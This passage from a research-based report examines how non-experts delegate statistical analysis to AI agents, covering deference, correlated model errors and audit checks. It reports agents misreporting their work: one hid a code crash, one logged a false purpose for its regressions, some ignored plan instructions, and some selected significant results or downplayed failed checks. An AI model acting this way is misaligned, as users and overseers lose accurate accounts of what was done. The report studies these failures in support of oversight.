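No non-experts took part, so the trial can't show how often they would follow an agent. They might follow it more often than the experts did, since they have less knowledge with which to question its choices, but the experts' rate of 86% leaves limited room for an increase. Among the analysts, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But a sample of 50 people who all know causal inference is too small and too uniform to show that expertise makes no difference.

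The analysts in the trial and a non-expert differ more clearly in what happens when they follow the agent. Both options in the trial were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent still produced an acceptable analysis. A non-expert gets whatever the model chooses, including methods that don't apply to the data. The analysts would probably have rejected some outright mistakes, although the trial did not test this. The nurse doesn't know enough statistics to reject a two-sample test.

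Experts may not catch a tool's errors either. The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software, though six is a small sample.

Non-experts know what they want to find out, an advantage that the trial's design hides. Three of the trial's four decisions depend at least partly on what the board wanted to know. A farmer on the board could say whether the cooperative cares about yield per hectare or yield for the money spent, whether it wants to help the typical farm or raise total production, and whether it plans to offer the service to everyone. Only the method of comparison depends mainly on statistics. The experts were new to farming and couldn't question a real board, so they may have been less able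 than that farmer to make the other three decisions.

Non-experts could overrule many important choices if the model explained them in terms of what the analysis is for. For example, they can answer "Should large farms count more than small ones?", but few would recognise the same choice in a statement that the regression used production weights.

### What expertise changes when people direct an agent

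Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that knowing the subject helps. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read the transcripts and attributed each decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but about 20% of execution decisions, such as what code to write.

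That division of labour is less reassuring than it sounds, because a statistical choice can fall on either side of it. If the nurse asks to compare readings from before and after treatment, choosing a paired or two-sample test is part of the approach. In R, it is also one setting in a line of code that the agent would normally write without asking.

Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, from novice to expert, based on how precise their directions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The strictest measure of success, "verified success", required hard evidence such as passing tests. Anthropic adjusted the figures below for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software.

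| Outcome | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after running into trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

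Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so users may need only a working knowledge of the task. They did not need to be programmers, since in sessions that produced code, people in software-related occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices when the script handles a case wrongly.

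Experts could hand the agent longer stretches of work than novices could, perhaps because they had specified more of it and knew what to check. An expert's prompt set off about 12 actions on average, compared with 5 for a novice's. *Agents amplify expertise and ignorance* (Ma, 2026) describes a similar experience of building a Bayesian model with an agent in front of an audience. The work went quickly, but every prompt drew on years of judgement.

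These figures don't show that expertise caused the success. The measure of expertise also partly overlaps with the outcome, because a user who corrects Claude gets a higher expertise rating and is more likely to recover from an error. A session can also be rated successful when the analysis is invalid, because the evidence for success includes the user's own approval. For example, the nurse could thank Claude for the wrong test. Mistakes that users don't notice leave less trace in a transcript, so the novices' statistical results probably look better than they are.

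A nurse who knows blood pressure but not statistics might notice some problems in an analysis, such as an implausible reading of 200 or a change of equipment halfway through the study. That knowledge doesn't help the nurse judge a penalty strength or a prior distribution. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026) makes the more general point that bad defaults are harder to recognise outside one's own field. Lopopolo, an experienced software engineer, dislikes many of the models' default choices in software and is therefore less willing to trust them in accounting or law.

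### Choosing the better-looking report

Users who can't assess a method may judge the report instead. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this on a website where people submit a dataset and a task, receive two complete analyses from different models, and vote for one without knowing which model wrote it. The study collected 2,038 votes from 779 users over four months.

In the 1,751 votes with a recorded reason, the most common reasons were that the winning analysis was more complete (60.9%), was more accurate (48.5%) and had better charts (31.8%). Sun and colleagues then estimated which features of an analysis were associated with winning, after accounting for the models and the other features. An increase of one standard deviation in figures, tables or running time was associated with about 60% to 70% higher odds of winning. Word count had no clear effect of its own.

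Three language models also judged 500 of the pairs, and each agreed with the human vote about two-thirds of the time. People chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of cases, compared with an average of 56.7% for the models. In their written explanations, the models put more weight on validation, consistent numbers and statistical support for the conclusions.

In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the report that the judges considered more correct in 40.5% of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. In one pair, which involved survival analysis (the study of the time until an event such as death or relapse), all three judges preferred the same report. Two explained that it properly handled people whose event had not yet happened when the study ended, and that it did not treat a non-significant result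 as proof that two groups were the same. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

This is limited evidence that users may fail to notice errors. The judges themselves described certain reports as "more correct", so it is unsurprising that they often voted for them. The 40.5% is 15 of 37 votes, which is consistent with choosing at random. Sun and colleagues don't report the users' statistical expertise. A user with a real purpose may also have had good reasons to prefer a clearer report with a small technical weakness.

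A chart can help a non-expert notice an error if it shows the data and not only the model's conclusion. If the nurse saw a chart with one line per patient from the first reading to the second, all five lines would slope downwards, and the nurse might ask why the reported result was "no significant difference". A chart of two averages with wide error bars would instead seem to support the wrong test.

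### When deferring is the better bet

Research on reliance usually defines a good user as one who accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice. A non-expert can't easily do both. Suppose a model makes the right choice with probability p. The user overturns a share f of its right choices and corrects a share h of its wrong ones. The share of final choices that are right is then

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

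If a model chooses correctly 90% of the time, and a user corrects 40% of its wrong choices but overturns 10% of its right ones, the share of right choices falls to 85% (81% left alone plus 4% corrected). This happens even though the user is four times as likely to correct a wrong choice as to overturn a right one. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same user raises the share to 70% (54% plus 16%).

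Let p be the probability that the model's choice is right, h the probability that the user overrules a wrong choice, and f the probability that the user overrules a right one. Overruling helps only when h / f is greater than p / (1 − p). If the model is right 90% of the time, the user must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong choice as a right one. If the model is right 60% of the time, the ratio only has to exceed 1.5. It can therefore be rational to follow a better-informed adviser even when the user knows it makes mistakes.

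Users don't know p for their own request. It may be high for a standard test on clean data and much lower for data with a hidden flaw, as GPT-5.4's results on P-Bench suggest. The nurse can't easily tell these cases apart, and a wrong choice is also harder to recognise when the problem is hard. A persuasive explanation doesn't show that the choice is right, because in the trial the agent argued persuasively for whichever side it was assigned by coin flip.

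An objection based on a half-remembered rule can do harm. Suppose the model correctly chooses the paired test, but the nurse recalls from a course that two columns of numbers require a two-sample test and insists on it. A model that tends to agree with its users might switch to the wrong test. It is safer for the nurse to object by stating a fact, such as that both columns come from the same five people, because this doesn't require knowing which test follows from it.

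Users can also refuse to act on a result without replacing it. If the tablets are expensive or risky, the nurse could ask a statistician to check the analysis. That takes time, but the nurse doesn't have to choose the right test.

When the model's test and the user's alternative are both defensible, switching between them isn't an error in itself, but switching to whichever gives a significant result is still p-hacking. The user should override the model only for a reason they would have accepted before seeing either p-value.

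### Designs that might help

According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents ask for the user's view before giving their own, or present the best argument for each option. They also suggest making decision points visible during the work and having people state their assumptions. The trial did not test these proposals, and there is little direct evidence that any of them would help non-experts choose better statistical methods.

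Analysts had a prior opinion in 38 cases. When the agent disagreed, they kept their original choice 40% of the time, while across all decisions analysts went against the agent only 14% of the time. A prior opinion may therefore offer some protection, which hints that asking users for their choice first might help. But most analysts still switched when the agent disagreed, and people who volunteer an opinion may be surer of it than people who form one because a program asks.

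A non-expert asked to choose between difference-in-differences and an adjusted comparison may have no opinion, or may guess. The agent could instead ask what decision the result will inform, who should be included, and how the data came about. The Maastricht prompt for students already includes a question about repeated measurements of the same subject. But the agent should avoid asking what result the user expects, because the answer could steer the analysis, as assigned beliefs did in some of the earlier experiments.

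An agent that argued both sides would have given the trial's analysts arguments they often didn't ask for. This approach suits choices such as how to weight the farms, where each option serves a different purpose. For the nurse's paired readings it could mislead, because a persuasive case for the two-sample test would make an error look like a reasonable choice. The agent would first have to distinguish wrong options from defensible ones, and the non-expert depends on it for that judgement.

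Even when both options are defensible, arguments alone may not help a non-expert choose between them. Seeing both results would often help more. If the service clears the cooperative's threshold under both weightings, the board can leave the choice alone, but if it clears the threshold under only one, the board knows to discuss which weighting to use.

Showing the user every choice is impractical. In DSArena, an analysis took an average of 28.5 tool calls (steps such as running a script or opening a file), and a user asked to approve each one would probably soon stop reading. Turner suggests giving the agent a file of standing instructions to state its judgement calls and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. This takes almost no effort to try, but Turner reports no test of it, and agents sometimes ignore written instructions, as they did in the fisheries experiments.

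Sun and colleagues propose that agents deliver a short first report, then run further checks while the user decides whether to redirect the work. This would let the user catch a misunderstanding before it shaped the rest of the analysis. But if the first report contains the main result, the user may redirect the work because the result is unwelcome. A safer first report would describe the question, the data and the planned choices, but leave out the p-value.

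Users can adopt some of these ideas without new software. KIberblick recommends that they note which choice they favour before writing the prompt, ask for the best argument for the opposite choice, and record which alternatives the agent offered and which ones they examined. It also reports the researchers' advice that organisations decide which judgements need to be independent and allow time for them, because a signature on a recommendation no longer shows that the signer weighed the alternatives.

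A future trial could reuse the coin flip to compare these designs. For example, if arguing both sides left analysts freer to choose, the flip rate would fall below 72 points. But a design could also lower the flip rate just by making people disagree more often, and their analyses could get worse. A trial with non-experts would therefore also need tasks with right and wrong answers, and agents that sometimes choose wrongly, so that researchers could count how many errors users correct and how many right choices they overturn.

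## Does handing over the choice leave fewer errors or different ones?

Letting the model choose probably results in fewer wrong tests and fewer copying mistakes. But it also introduces errors in code that the user can't read, and one model can repeat the same error for many users. Whether a user is better off depends on what they would have done without the model.

### The alternatives to delegation

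The nurse with five patients could run the analysis alone, use a package with menus, use software that selects a model automatically, or ask a statistician. An agent's error rate is of little use without the error rates of these alternatives for comparison.

Published research gives some idea of how people manage without AI, though researchers usually know more statistics than the nurse. *Research Design and Statistical Methods in Indian Medical Journals* found errors in 22.6% of the statistical analyses from 2013, hardly better than the 25% from 2003. Even among t-tests, one of the simplest methods, 24.5% had errors in 2013. *Evaluation of statistical methods applied in theses and dissertations* describes an earlier review of social science PhD theses, in which 53% had unmet assumptions and 24% used a method that did not suit the variables.

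People also tend to skip checks or check the wrong thing. For *Common misconceptions held by health researchers when interpreting linear regression assumptions* (Jones, Barnett and Vagenas, 2025), statisticians reviewed 95 health papers from 2019. Sixty of the papers (63%) reported no check of linear regression's four main assumptions, and none reported checking all four. The assumption of a normal distribution applies only to the residuals, which are the gaps between the observed values and the model's predictions. Of the 28 papers that checked for a normal distribution, only five checked the residuals, and many tested the raw data. Some researchers may have made checks they did not report, and a missing check does not make a result wrong. A more recent audit, *Statistical Reporting Quality in Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation Journals*, found that 19.9% of 433 articles applied tests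 without looking at the distribution of the data.

A package with menus removes the programming but leaves the choice of test to the user. Sometimes the menus happen to make a wrong choice harder. SPSS, for example, requires a column of group labels for a two-sample test, and the nurse's spreadsheet has no such column. Other programs recommend a test based on the user's answers to questions about the study. This would suit the nurse, who knows that both readings came from the same people, but it leaves the rest of the analysis undone.

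Automated machine learning software tries many prediction models and settings and keeps those that score best. Huang and Tao (2025), in *A human-centered automated machine learning agent with large language models*, note that users of the usual tools still need technical knowledge to structure their data and configure the software. Their agent, which takes requests in plain language, outperformed such tools on ten datasets. But the test measured only predictive performance, and a model can perform well while predicting the wrong outcome. Given the child-welfare records, ordinary automated software would, without warning, predict whichever column the user named, and so make the same mistake that Zhang and Coston found in language models.

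A statistician is the strongest alternative. In *The incremental value of the contribution of a biostatistician*, health papers with a biostatistician as an author scored 1.60 points higher than those without on a 0 to 11 quality scale (95% confidence interval 0.92 to 2.28). Teams that work with statisticians may also be more careful in other ways, so randomised evidence is more convincing. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled two randomised trials at a Spanish medical journal, with 105 manuscripts in total. Adding a statistical reviewer raised the quality of the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the average manuscript with a statistical reviewer would score higher than about 72% of those without one.

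Statisticians also disagree, and many people don't have access to one. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers* (Jones et al., 2025) recommends involving statisticians from the design of a study onwards, but a nurse analysing data in a spreadsheet is unlikely to have that option.

No study has compared all these alternatives on the same task. The closest evidence is the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues. Serious flaws were much rarer among analysts with an agent, but those without one had chosen to work without it.

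### Twenty professionals and a missing column

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave the same data science task to 20 data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers at a large technology company. Each participant had 30 minutes to work with an agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6, while thinking aloud. The researchers classed eight participants as experts and twelve as novices, based on self-reported data science experience and confidence.

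The task came from a real hiring assessment. Participants had to build a prototype that predicts which employees will leave a company. As the instructions mentioned, the dataset did not record who had left, so participants had to invent a stand-in for leaving and explain what the results could and could not show.

When left to itself, the agent tended to make the prediction circular, a mistake called label leakage. Suppose it labels everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as likely to leave, then trains a program to predict that label from hours worked. The program will be almost perfectly accurate because the label is defined by hours worked. A non-expert would probably take the high accuracy as a sign of success, even though the program has learned nothing about who resigns.

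Ma and colleagues scored each participant's work for completeness and validity. The validity score covered how participants handled the missing information, the stand-in and the testing of the model. The table groups participants by how they began.

| How the participant began | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
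| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and split up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

Participants who kept more of the decisions finished less of the task (correlation −0.59) but understood their work better (correlation 0.73). Two designers completed the task but could not answer any of the researchers' questions about how their model worked. One data scientist answered every question but completed only an eighth of the task.

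Ma and colleagues conclude, on weaker evidence, that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Only 17 participants produced enough work to score for validity, and the gap between those with high and low understanding (62% and 51%) was not statistically significant. Expertise gave little protection against leakage. Of the 15 participants who built a model, 11 (four of the six experts and seven of the nine novices) built a circular one without noticing.

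The experts who did best looked at the data before asking for a model, worked in small steps, told the agent which method to use and challenged its output. Only two participants noticed or deliberately avoided the leakage, and both were data scientists who worked this way. Experts who handed everything over lost this advantage. One gave the work to three subagents (agents that the main agent directs) and ran out of time before reviewing the result. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding.

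Novices had fewer ways to catch the problem. One asked the agent whether the prototype included every required output, and another had agents criticise each other's work, but both submitted complete work with a circular model. A third kept reading the agent's output but admitted, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". Participants who trusted AI more before the task were more confident in their results afterwards, but their work was no better.

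Everyone who did the main task used an agent, so the study can't show whether delegation added errors. The company had originally given the same task to job applicants, who had several days and no AI. A designer with only 30 minutes would probably have produced no model at all without the agent, but produced a misleading analysis with it.

Error rates are harder to compare when an agent also leads more people to attempt an analysis. Suppose 100 nurses have a question about their data. Without an agent, 20 attempt an analysis and 10 get it right. With an agent, 80 finish one and 60 get it right. The error rate falls from 50% to 25%, but the number of wrong analyses doubles from 10 to 20. Most people would accept the extra wrong analyses in return for more right ones if a wrong answer only wastes an afternoon, but not if it changes a patient's treatment.

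### Good plans and faulty code

*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five stages of a clinical analysis: proposing a question, planning, preparing the data, running the analysis and describing the results. The researchers used data from a published study of patients treated at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London for macular degeneration, which damages central vision. They had that study's code and results for comparison.

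The study tested three Claude products on three kinds of request, with three runs of each combination, for a total of 27. In nine runs, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, the researchers gave Claude the study's aims, and it wrote a plan and carried it out. In the last nine, the researchers gave it a detailed plan.

The agent did best at choosing the method. In all nine of its plans, it correctly proposed Cox regression and the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates how many patients have reached an outcome by each point in time. The Kaplan–Meier results were nearly identical in all 17 analyses that finished.

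The code was less reliable. In six of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, it used "greater than" where the original analysis used "greater than or equal to". This left out 184 of the 5,978 eyes in the first analysis. The same error appeared in every repeat with two of the three products, so a user who reran the request to check the number would have got the same wrong number.

Two of the best plans led to the worst code. One plan correctly treated sharpness of vision as a number, but its code sorted it into categories and crashed. The agent fixed the code and reported the new results without mentioning the crash. The other plan excluded the number of injections from the Cox regression, but its code included it.

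Giving the agent the researchers' own plan fixed one error but exposed another. Seven of the eight completed runs now included the right number of eyes, but the agent repeatedly added the number of injections to the regression, despite an instruction in the plan not to and an explanation of why. The original hazard ratio was 1.43, meaning that at any given time, an eye that started with vision five letters better on the test chart was 43% more likely to reach the target. Four runs came close to that, and the other four gave ratios between 1.22 and 1.26. A user who read only the plan would have approved an analysis that the agent did not run. Similarly, few failures in P-Bench were due to the wrong statistical method.

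Some results differed because of the unit used, not because of an error. Several runs reported the hazard ratio per letter (1.075) instead of per five letters. Since 1.075⁵ is about 1.44, the results are nearly the same, but a clinician might read the per-letter figure as a much weaker effect.

The agent did much better at copying results into text, which people often get wrong. According to *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science*, 63% of psychology articles contained at least one p-value that did not match the other reported figures. In 20.5% of articles, at least one of these errors changed whether the result was significant. The agent's summaries of its results matched its records in nearly all runs.

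Accurate copying also passes on any error in the code. In one run, the agent split the patients' records into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which made the model's predictions look better than they were. In the same run, another result came out reversed, and the agent called it a paradox instead of looking for a mistake. Of the 17 longer summaries, eight were fully satisfactory, seven had minor problems and two could have misled a clinician, including one that wrongly concluded that one drug was better than another.

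Delegation did not remove the human habit of skipping checks. Cox regression assumes that a hazard ratio stays the same over time, but the agent did not test this in any run until the researchers asked. It then ran diagnostic checks in 17 of 18 runs. The published analysis, which specialists did without the agent, had the same weakness. Several of its variables broke the assumption, and its code did not account for the similarity between eyes from the same patient.

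The study covers one cleaned dataset and one model from early 2026, so its error rates may not apply to newer models. To catch errors like these, a statistician would have to spend time comparing the plan with the code, which the nurse probably couldn't do.

### Why better analyses can make a worse literature

An error that is rare for each user can still matter if many users share it. Suppose a reviewer averages n results. Each has a typical error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the average has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², all divided by n². Taking the square root gives its standard error:

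σ√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

With σ = 1 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.10 if the errors are independent and 0.55 if ρ = 0.3. Four independent results would be more informative than the hundred correlated ones, because their standard error would be 0.50. Adding more correlated results barely reduces the standard error, which can never fall below σ√ρ, or 0.548 here. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, notes that this floor is a classical result from investment portfolio theory.

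Now suppose an agent halves the typical error of each analysis but makes the errors more alike.

| Who does the 100 analyses | Typical error of each | Correlation | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with independent errors | 1.0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| People with slightly similar errors | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Agents with moderately similar errors | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| Agents with very similar errors | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.44 |

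Every user of the agent is better off in this example. The average gets worse if people's own errors would have been independent, but it may improve if people also tend to make the same mistakes.

Human researchers often make the same errors as one another. In Jones and colleagues' sample, 23 of the 28 papers that checked for normality did not check the residuals. *How Big of a Problem is Analytic Error in Secondary Analyses* examined research based on three large surveys, whose complex samples require special calculations of uncertainty. Only 4.0% of the journal articles did these calculations appropriately. Textbooks, supervisors and software defaults can spread an error through a field much as a language model can.

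The formula also exaggerates the danger when studies use different data, because ρ applies only to error that comes from the analysis. Chance differences between the patients in each study are independent whichever model analyses them. The danger also depends on how reviewers combine the studies. If a hundred clinics with data like the nurse's all used a model that ran the two-sample test, nearly all would report no significant difference. A reviewer who counted significant results would conclude that the tablets do nothing, but one who averaged the falls in blood pressure would get the right average, because both tests estimate the same fall.

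### How often different models make the same mistake

Other language models often make the same mistakes as each other, as the panel of nine AI judges did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, each user may therefore see fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more similar across models.

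Chen found that the errors of 15 models available in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.1, had average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 on two sets of questions. Choosing models from different companies lowered the correlation only slightly. In a larger test, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the rate expected from a standard calculation using the pairwise correlations. An average correlation can therefore understate how often all the models are wrong at once.

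The figures differ in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, three forecasts are worth only about 1.2 independent ones.

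Part of this overlap may come from the questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) looked at rough estimates of unknown quantities and found correlations of 0.37 to 0.60 between different models and 0.73 to 0.91 between answers from the same model, so switching models gives more variety than asking the same one again. The paper notes that similar training text could cause these correlations, but so could features of the questions or mistakes in the answer key.

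None of these studies measured choices of statistical method, where the evidence is more mixed. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration experiment, Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models per run as Codex. Both agents' estimates were mostly similar to the human teams' estimates. The clearest exception was a combined scale of support for social policies, where both agents' estimates differed from the human ones in the same direction. The researchers suspect that both agents built the scale from a more uniform set of survey questions than the human teams did. A reader might wrongly take the agents' agreement on that scale as independent confirmation.

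### When delegation is the better choice

The case for delegation is strongest when the user has no statistician, the question fits a standard method and the user can explain how the data came about. Without the agent, that user may choose the wrong test or give up. Delegation is also fast and cheap. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents through three rounds of analysis in about 25 hours for $1,558. They estimate that the earlier project with 164 human teams took about 27 years of work. The tasks differed, but the gap in time is so large that this hardly matters.

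The case is stronger still when tested software does the calculations. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that helps staff run randomised comparisons of product changes. The agent speeds up the work around each experiment but leaves fixed statistical procedures in place. Those procedures should prevent errors like the 184 missing eyes if the software also selects which rows to include. However, Daley and colleagues report that the agent's strong tendency to help still threatened statistical validity.

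Caution matters more when the hard part is deciding what the data can show, as with the employee data that had no record of who had left. An agent can finish such a task quickly, and the user may be unable to tell that the result is meaningless. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a study of mathematical proofs in statistics, argues that AI help shifts the need for expertise to formulating the problem and verifying the result. Non-experts can help formulate the problem but usually need someone else to verify the result.

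Caution also matters more when other people will build on the result. If the nurse only wants to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile, a good agent is probably better than an unaided guess, and the larger study can correct a mistake. But a committee writing treatment guidelines from a hundred such analyses needs to know how many relied on the same model, and it may learn more from a few independent analyses than from another hundred by that model.

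## How can the model's choices be checked and audited?

A non-expert can run several checks, such as saving a plan before seeing any results, trying the model on data with a known answer, and repeating the request. These checks can expose an analysis that is unstable, or one that the model chose because of the result it gave. They are much worse at showing whether the plan suits the question. Judging that takes someone who knows statistics and someone who knows how the data were produced.

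The table lists the checks in the order that a user or organisation would apply them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Can a non-expert do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed before the results | Choosing an analysis for its result | A bad plan, or code that departs from it | Can save one, but not judge it |
| Log of choices | Undisclosed choices and discarded analyses | Choices that nobody recorded | Can ask for one and check the facts in it |
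| Fixed rules | Broken assumptions that have a rule | Everything else | Yes, if the software has them |
| Trial with a known answer | False findings and missed effects | Problems that the trial data lack | Yes, for simple questions |
| Repeated runs | Unstable conclusions | Errors that every run repeats | Yes |
| Multiverse analysis | Conclusions that depend on a listed choice | Unlisted choices, and wrong options on the list | Needs help with the list |
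| Review by a statistician | Unsuitable methods and faulty code | Facts that nobody mentioned | No, but can supply the facts |

### A plan fixed before the results

A useful plan states the estimand, the rows and variables to use, how to treat missing or extreme values, which test to run, and what result would count as support. The nurse could plan to compare each patient's two readings, estimate the average fall with a paired t-test, and call it significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The nurse can keep the results from influencing the plan by describing the columns to the model and holding back the readings until it has written the plan.

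He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, gave eleven language models randomised experiments in which the treatment had no effect, 240 for each model. The models had ten rounds to revise their analysis and saw the estimated effect as they went along. When they could choose which analysis of the same data to report, they reported a significant effect in 11.1% of experiments, although a valid test should do so in about 5%. Their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, found a significant effect in 7.5%.

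He and colleagues also tested a way for the model to keep learning from the data by splitting each experiment into batches. The model fixed its analysis of each batch before seeing that batch's outcomes, then used them to improve its analysis of later batches only. The final estimate used every observation, which would not have been possible if the user had set half the rows aside. The false-positive rate was 6.8%, still above 5%, so fixing the analysis removes errors that come from searching but not those that were already there. The method also works only for randomised experiments.

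The quality of a plan depends on the facts in it. *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes tests that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built from its own past work. In one test, Claude had to combine messy spreadsheets into figures comparable over time, although the definitions had changed partway through. No run succeeded when the prompt asked Claude to deal with such changes "as appropriate". About 20% succeeded when the prompt gave the year of the change, and all succeeded when it spelled out the new definition. The failed runs returned clean datasets with no sign of a problem.

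Nesta first tested Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no improvement with Claude Fable 5. Nesta advises analysts to write the plan themselves and have the agent carry it out. A non-expert can't write the statistical part of the plan, but may be the only person who knows that a definition changed.

### A log of choices and rejected alternatives

*Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that nobody can judge a choice independently without knowing its alternatives and the criterion for choosing between them. A log should therefore include both, and record whether the model had already seen the results. The nurse's log could look like this:

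| Choice | Chosen | Rejected | Reason | Results seen first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to estimate | Average fall | Share of patients below a clinical limit | The nurse asked how far pressure fell | No |
| How to compare readings | Within each patient | As two separate groups | The same five people gave both readings | No |
| Which test | Paired t-test | Signed-rank test | It uses the size of each fall | No |

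The nurse can check the first two reasons without knowing any statistics. The third is harder to judge, but the nurse can see from it that another test was available and ask for both results.

A model's account of its own work can be wrong. GPT-6-Luna, for example, logged the wrong purpose for its extra regressions. An automatic record of the code and its output is more reliable. *LEDGER* (2026) presents a tool that traces a reported finding back through charts and tables to the source data. In a test on air-quality readings, a reviewer could see that the agent had inspected the file before planning how to clean it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) uses records of every attempt to check whether an AI system reported only its best result.

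*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. Even when the full code is available, few non-experts would read hundreds of lines of it.

A plain description of the code may be more useful to them. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose turning each piece of code back into a literal sentence, which a person can compare with the original question. For the wrong test on the nurse's data, the sentence might be "This code treats the ten readings as coming from ten different people." The nurse would know at once that this is false. Eigner and colleagues warn that the sentence may misdescribe the code, so a match suggests but doesn't prove that the code answers the question. Nesta found a case where Claude's report described a reasonable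 way to measure how much each of several models contributed to a combined prediction, but its code used a different, invalid method.

### Fixed rules that test assumptions

Programmers can build checks into the software that run even if neither the user nor the model requests them. In Nie and Chen's *DSFlow* (2026), a language model proposes a method, and fixed tests can override its choice. For regression, the tests check for a few extreme records that strongly influence the fitted line. If they find any, the software switches to a robust method, which limits each record's influence. For clustering, they check for shapes that k-means can't separate, such as one ring inside another.

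Nie and Chen simulated 80 datasets and paired each with a proposed method, which was suitable for half of them. The system ran the expected method on 77 datasets when its tests could override the proposal, and on 40 when they could not. Because Nie and Chen had corrected a clustering rule during this work, they then tried the system on 40 new datasets, and it was right on 39. But the new datasets came from the same four simulation procedures as the first 80, so the result doesn't show how the rules would handle an unanticipated problem.

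Simple rules can also catch absurd results. For *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, researchers had agents reanalyse published studies and checked by hand any effect larger than ten standard deviations. They found 20 such effects in 6,300 runs. In nine of these, the agent had run a signed-rank test on five observations and labelled the test statistic, 15, as a z-score, which became an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The nurse's patients would also give 15, because the ranks of five falls add up to 15.

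*Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation* (2026) applies such rules to reports of clinical trials. One rule is that the count in a subcategory can't exceed the count in the category that contains it. A language model may suggest other problems, but only fixed checks or human reviewers determine whether something is wrong.

A check also needs a rule, set in the software in advance, for what counts as a failure. Otherwise the model has more room to dismiss a failure. Nesta's analysts had concluded that a dataset broke core assumptions of a difference-in-differences analysis. When Claude redid the analysis, it did not reach that conclusion in any run, even when its estimates were nearly identical to theirs. It raised concerns in some runs, but in most it presented the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive.

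Non-experts can benefit from fixed rules without understanding them, but they can't easily tell what the rules leave out, such as whether two columns came from the same people.

### A trial on data with a known answer

The nurse could copy the spreadsheet and subtract another 5 points from every "after" reading. In the copy, every patient's pressure falls by at least 8 points, so a suitable analysis should find a clear fall. The paired test finds one, with a p-value below 0.0001, but the two-sample test still gives a p-value of about 0.4. If the model reported no significant difference, the nurse would know that something was wrong but not what the problem was.

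The nurse could test for false findings using a copy of the data with the effect removed. To make the copy, the nurse could toss a coin for each patient and swap the two readings if it landed heads. A non-expert could easily shuffle each column separately instead, since that is a common way to remove real relationships, but it would leave the average of each column unchanged and so preserve the effect. One false finding proves little, because a valid test at the 0.05 level should produce about five in 100 such copies of a larger dataset. It would produce more than ten only about 1% of the time.

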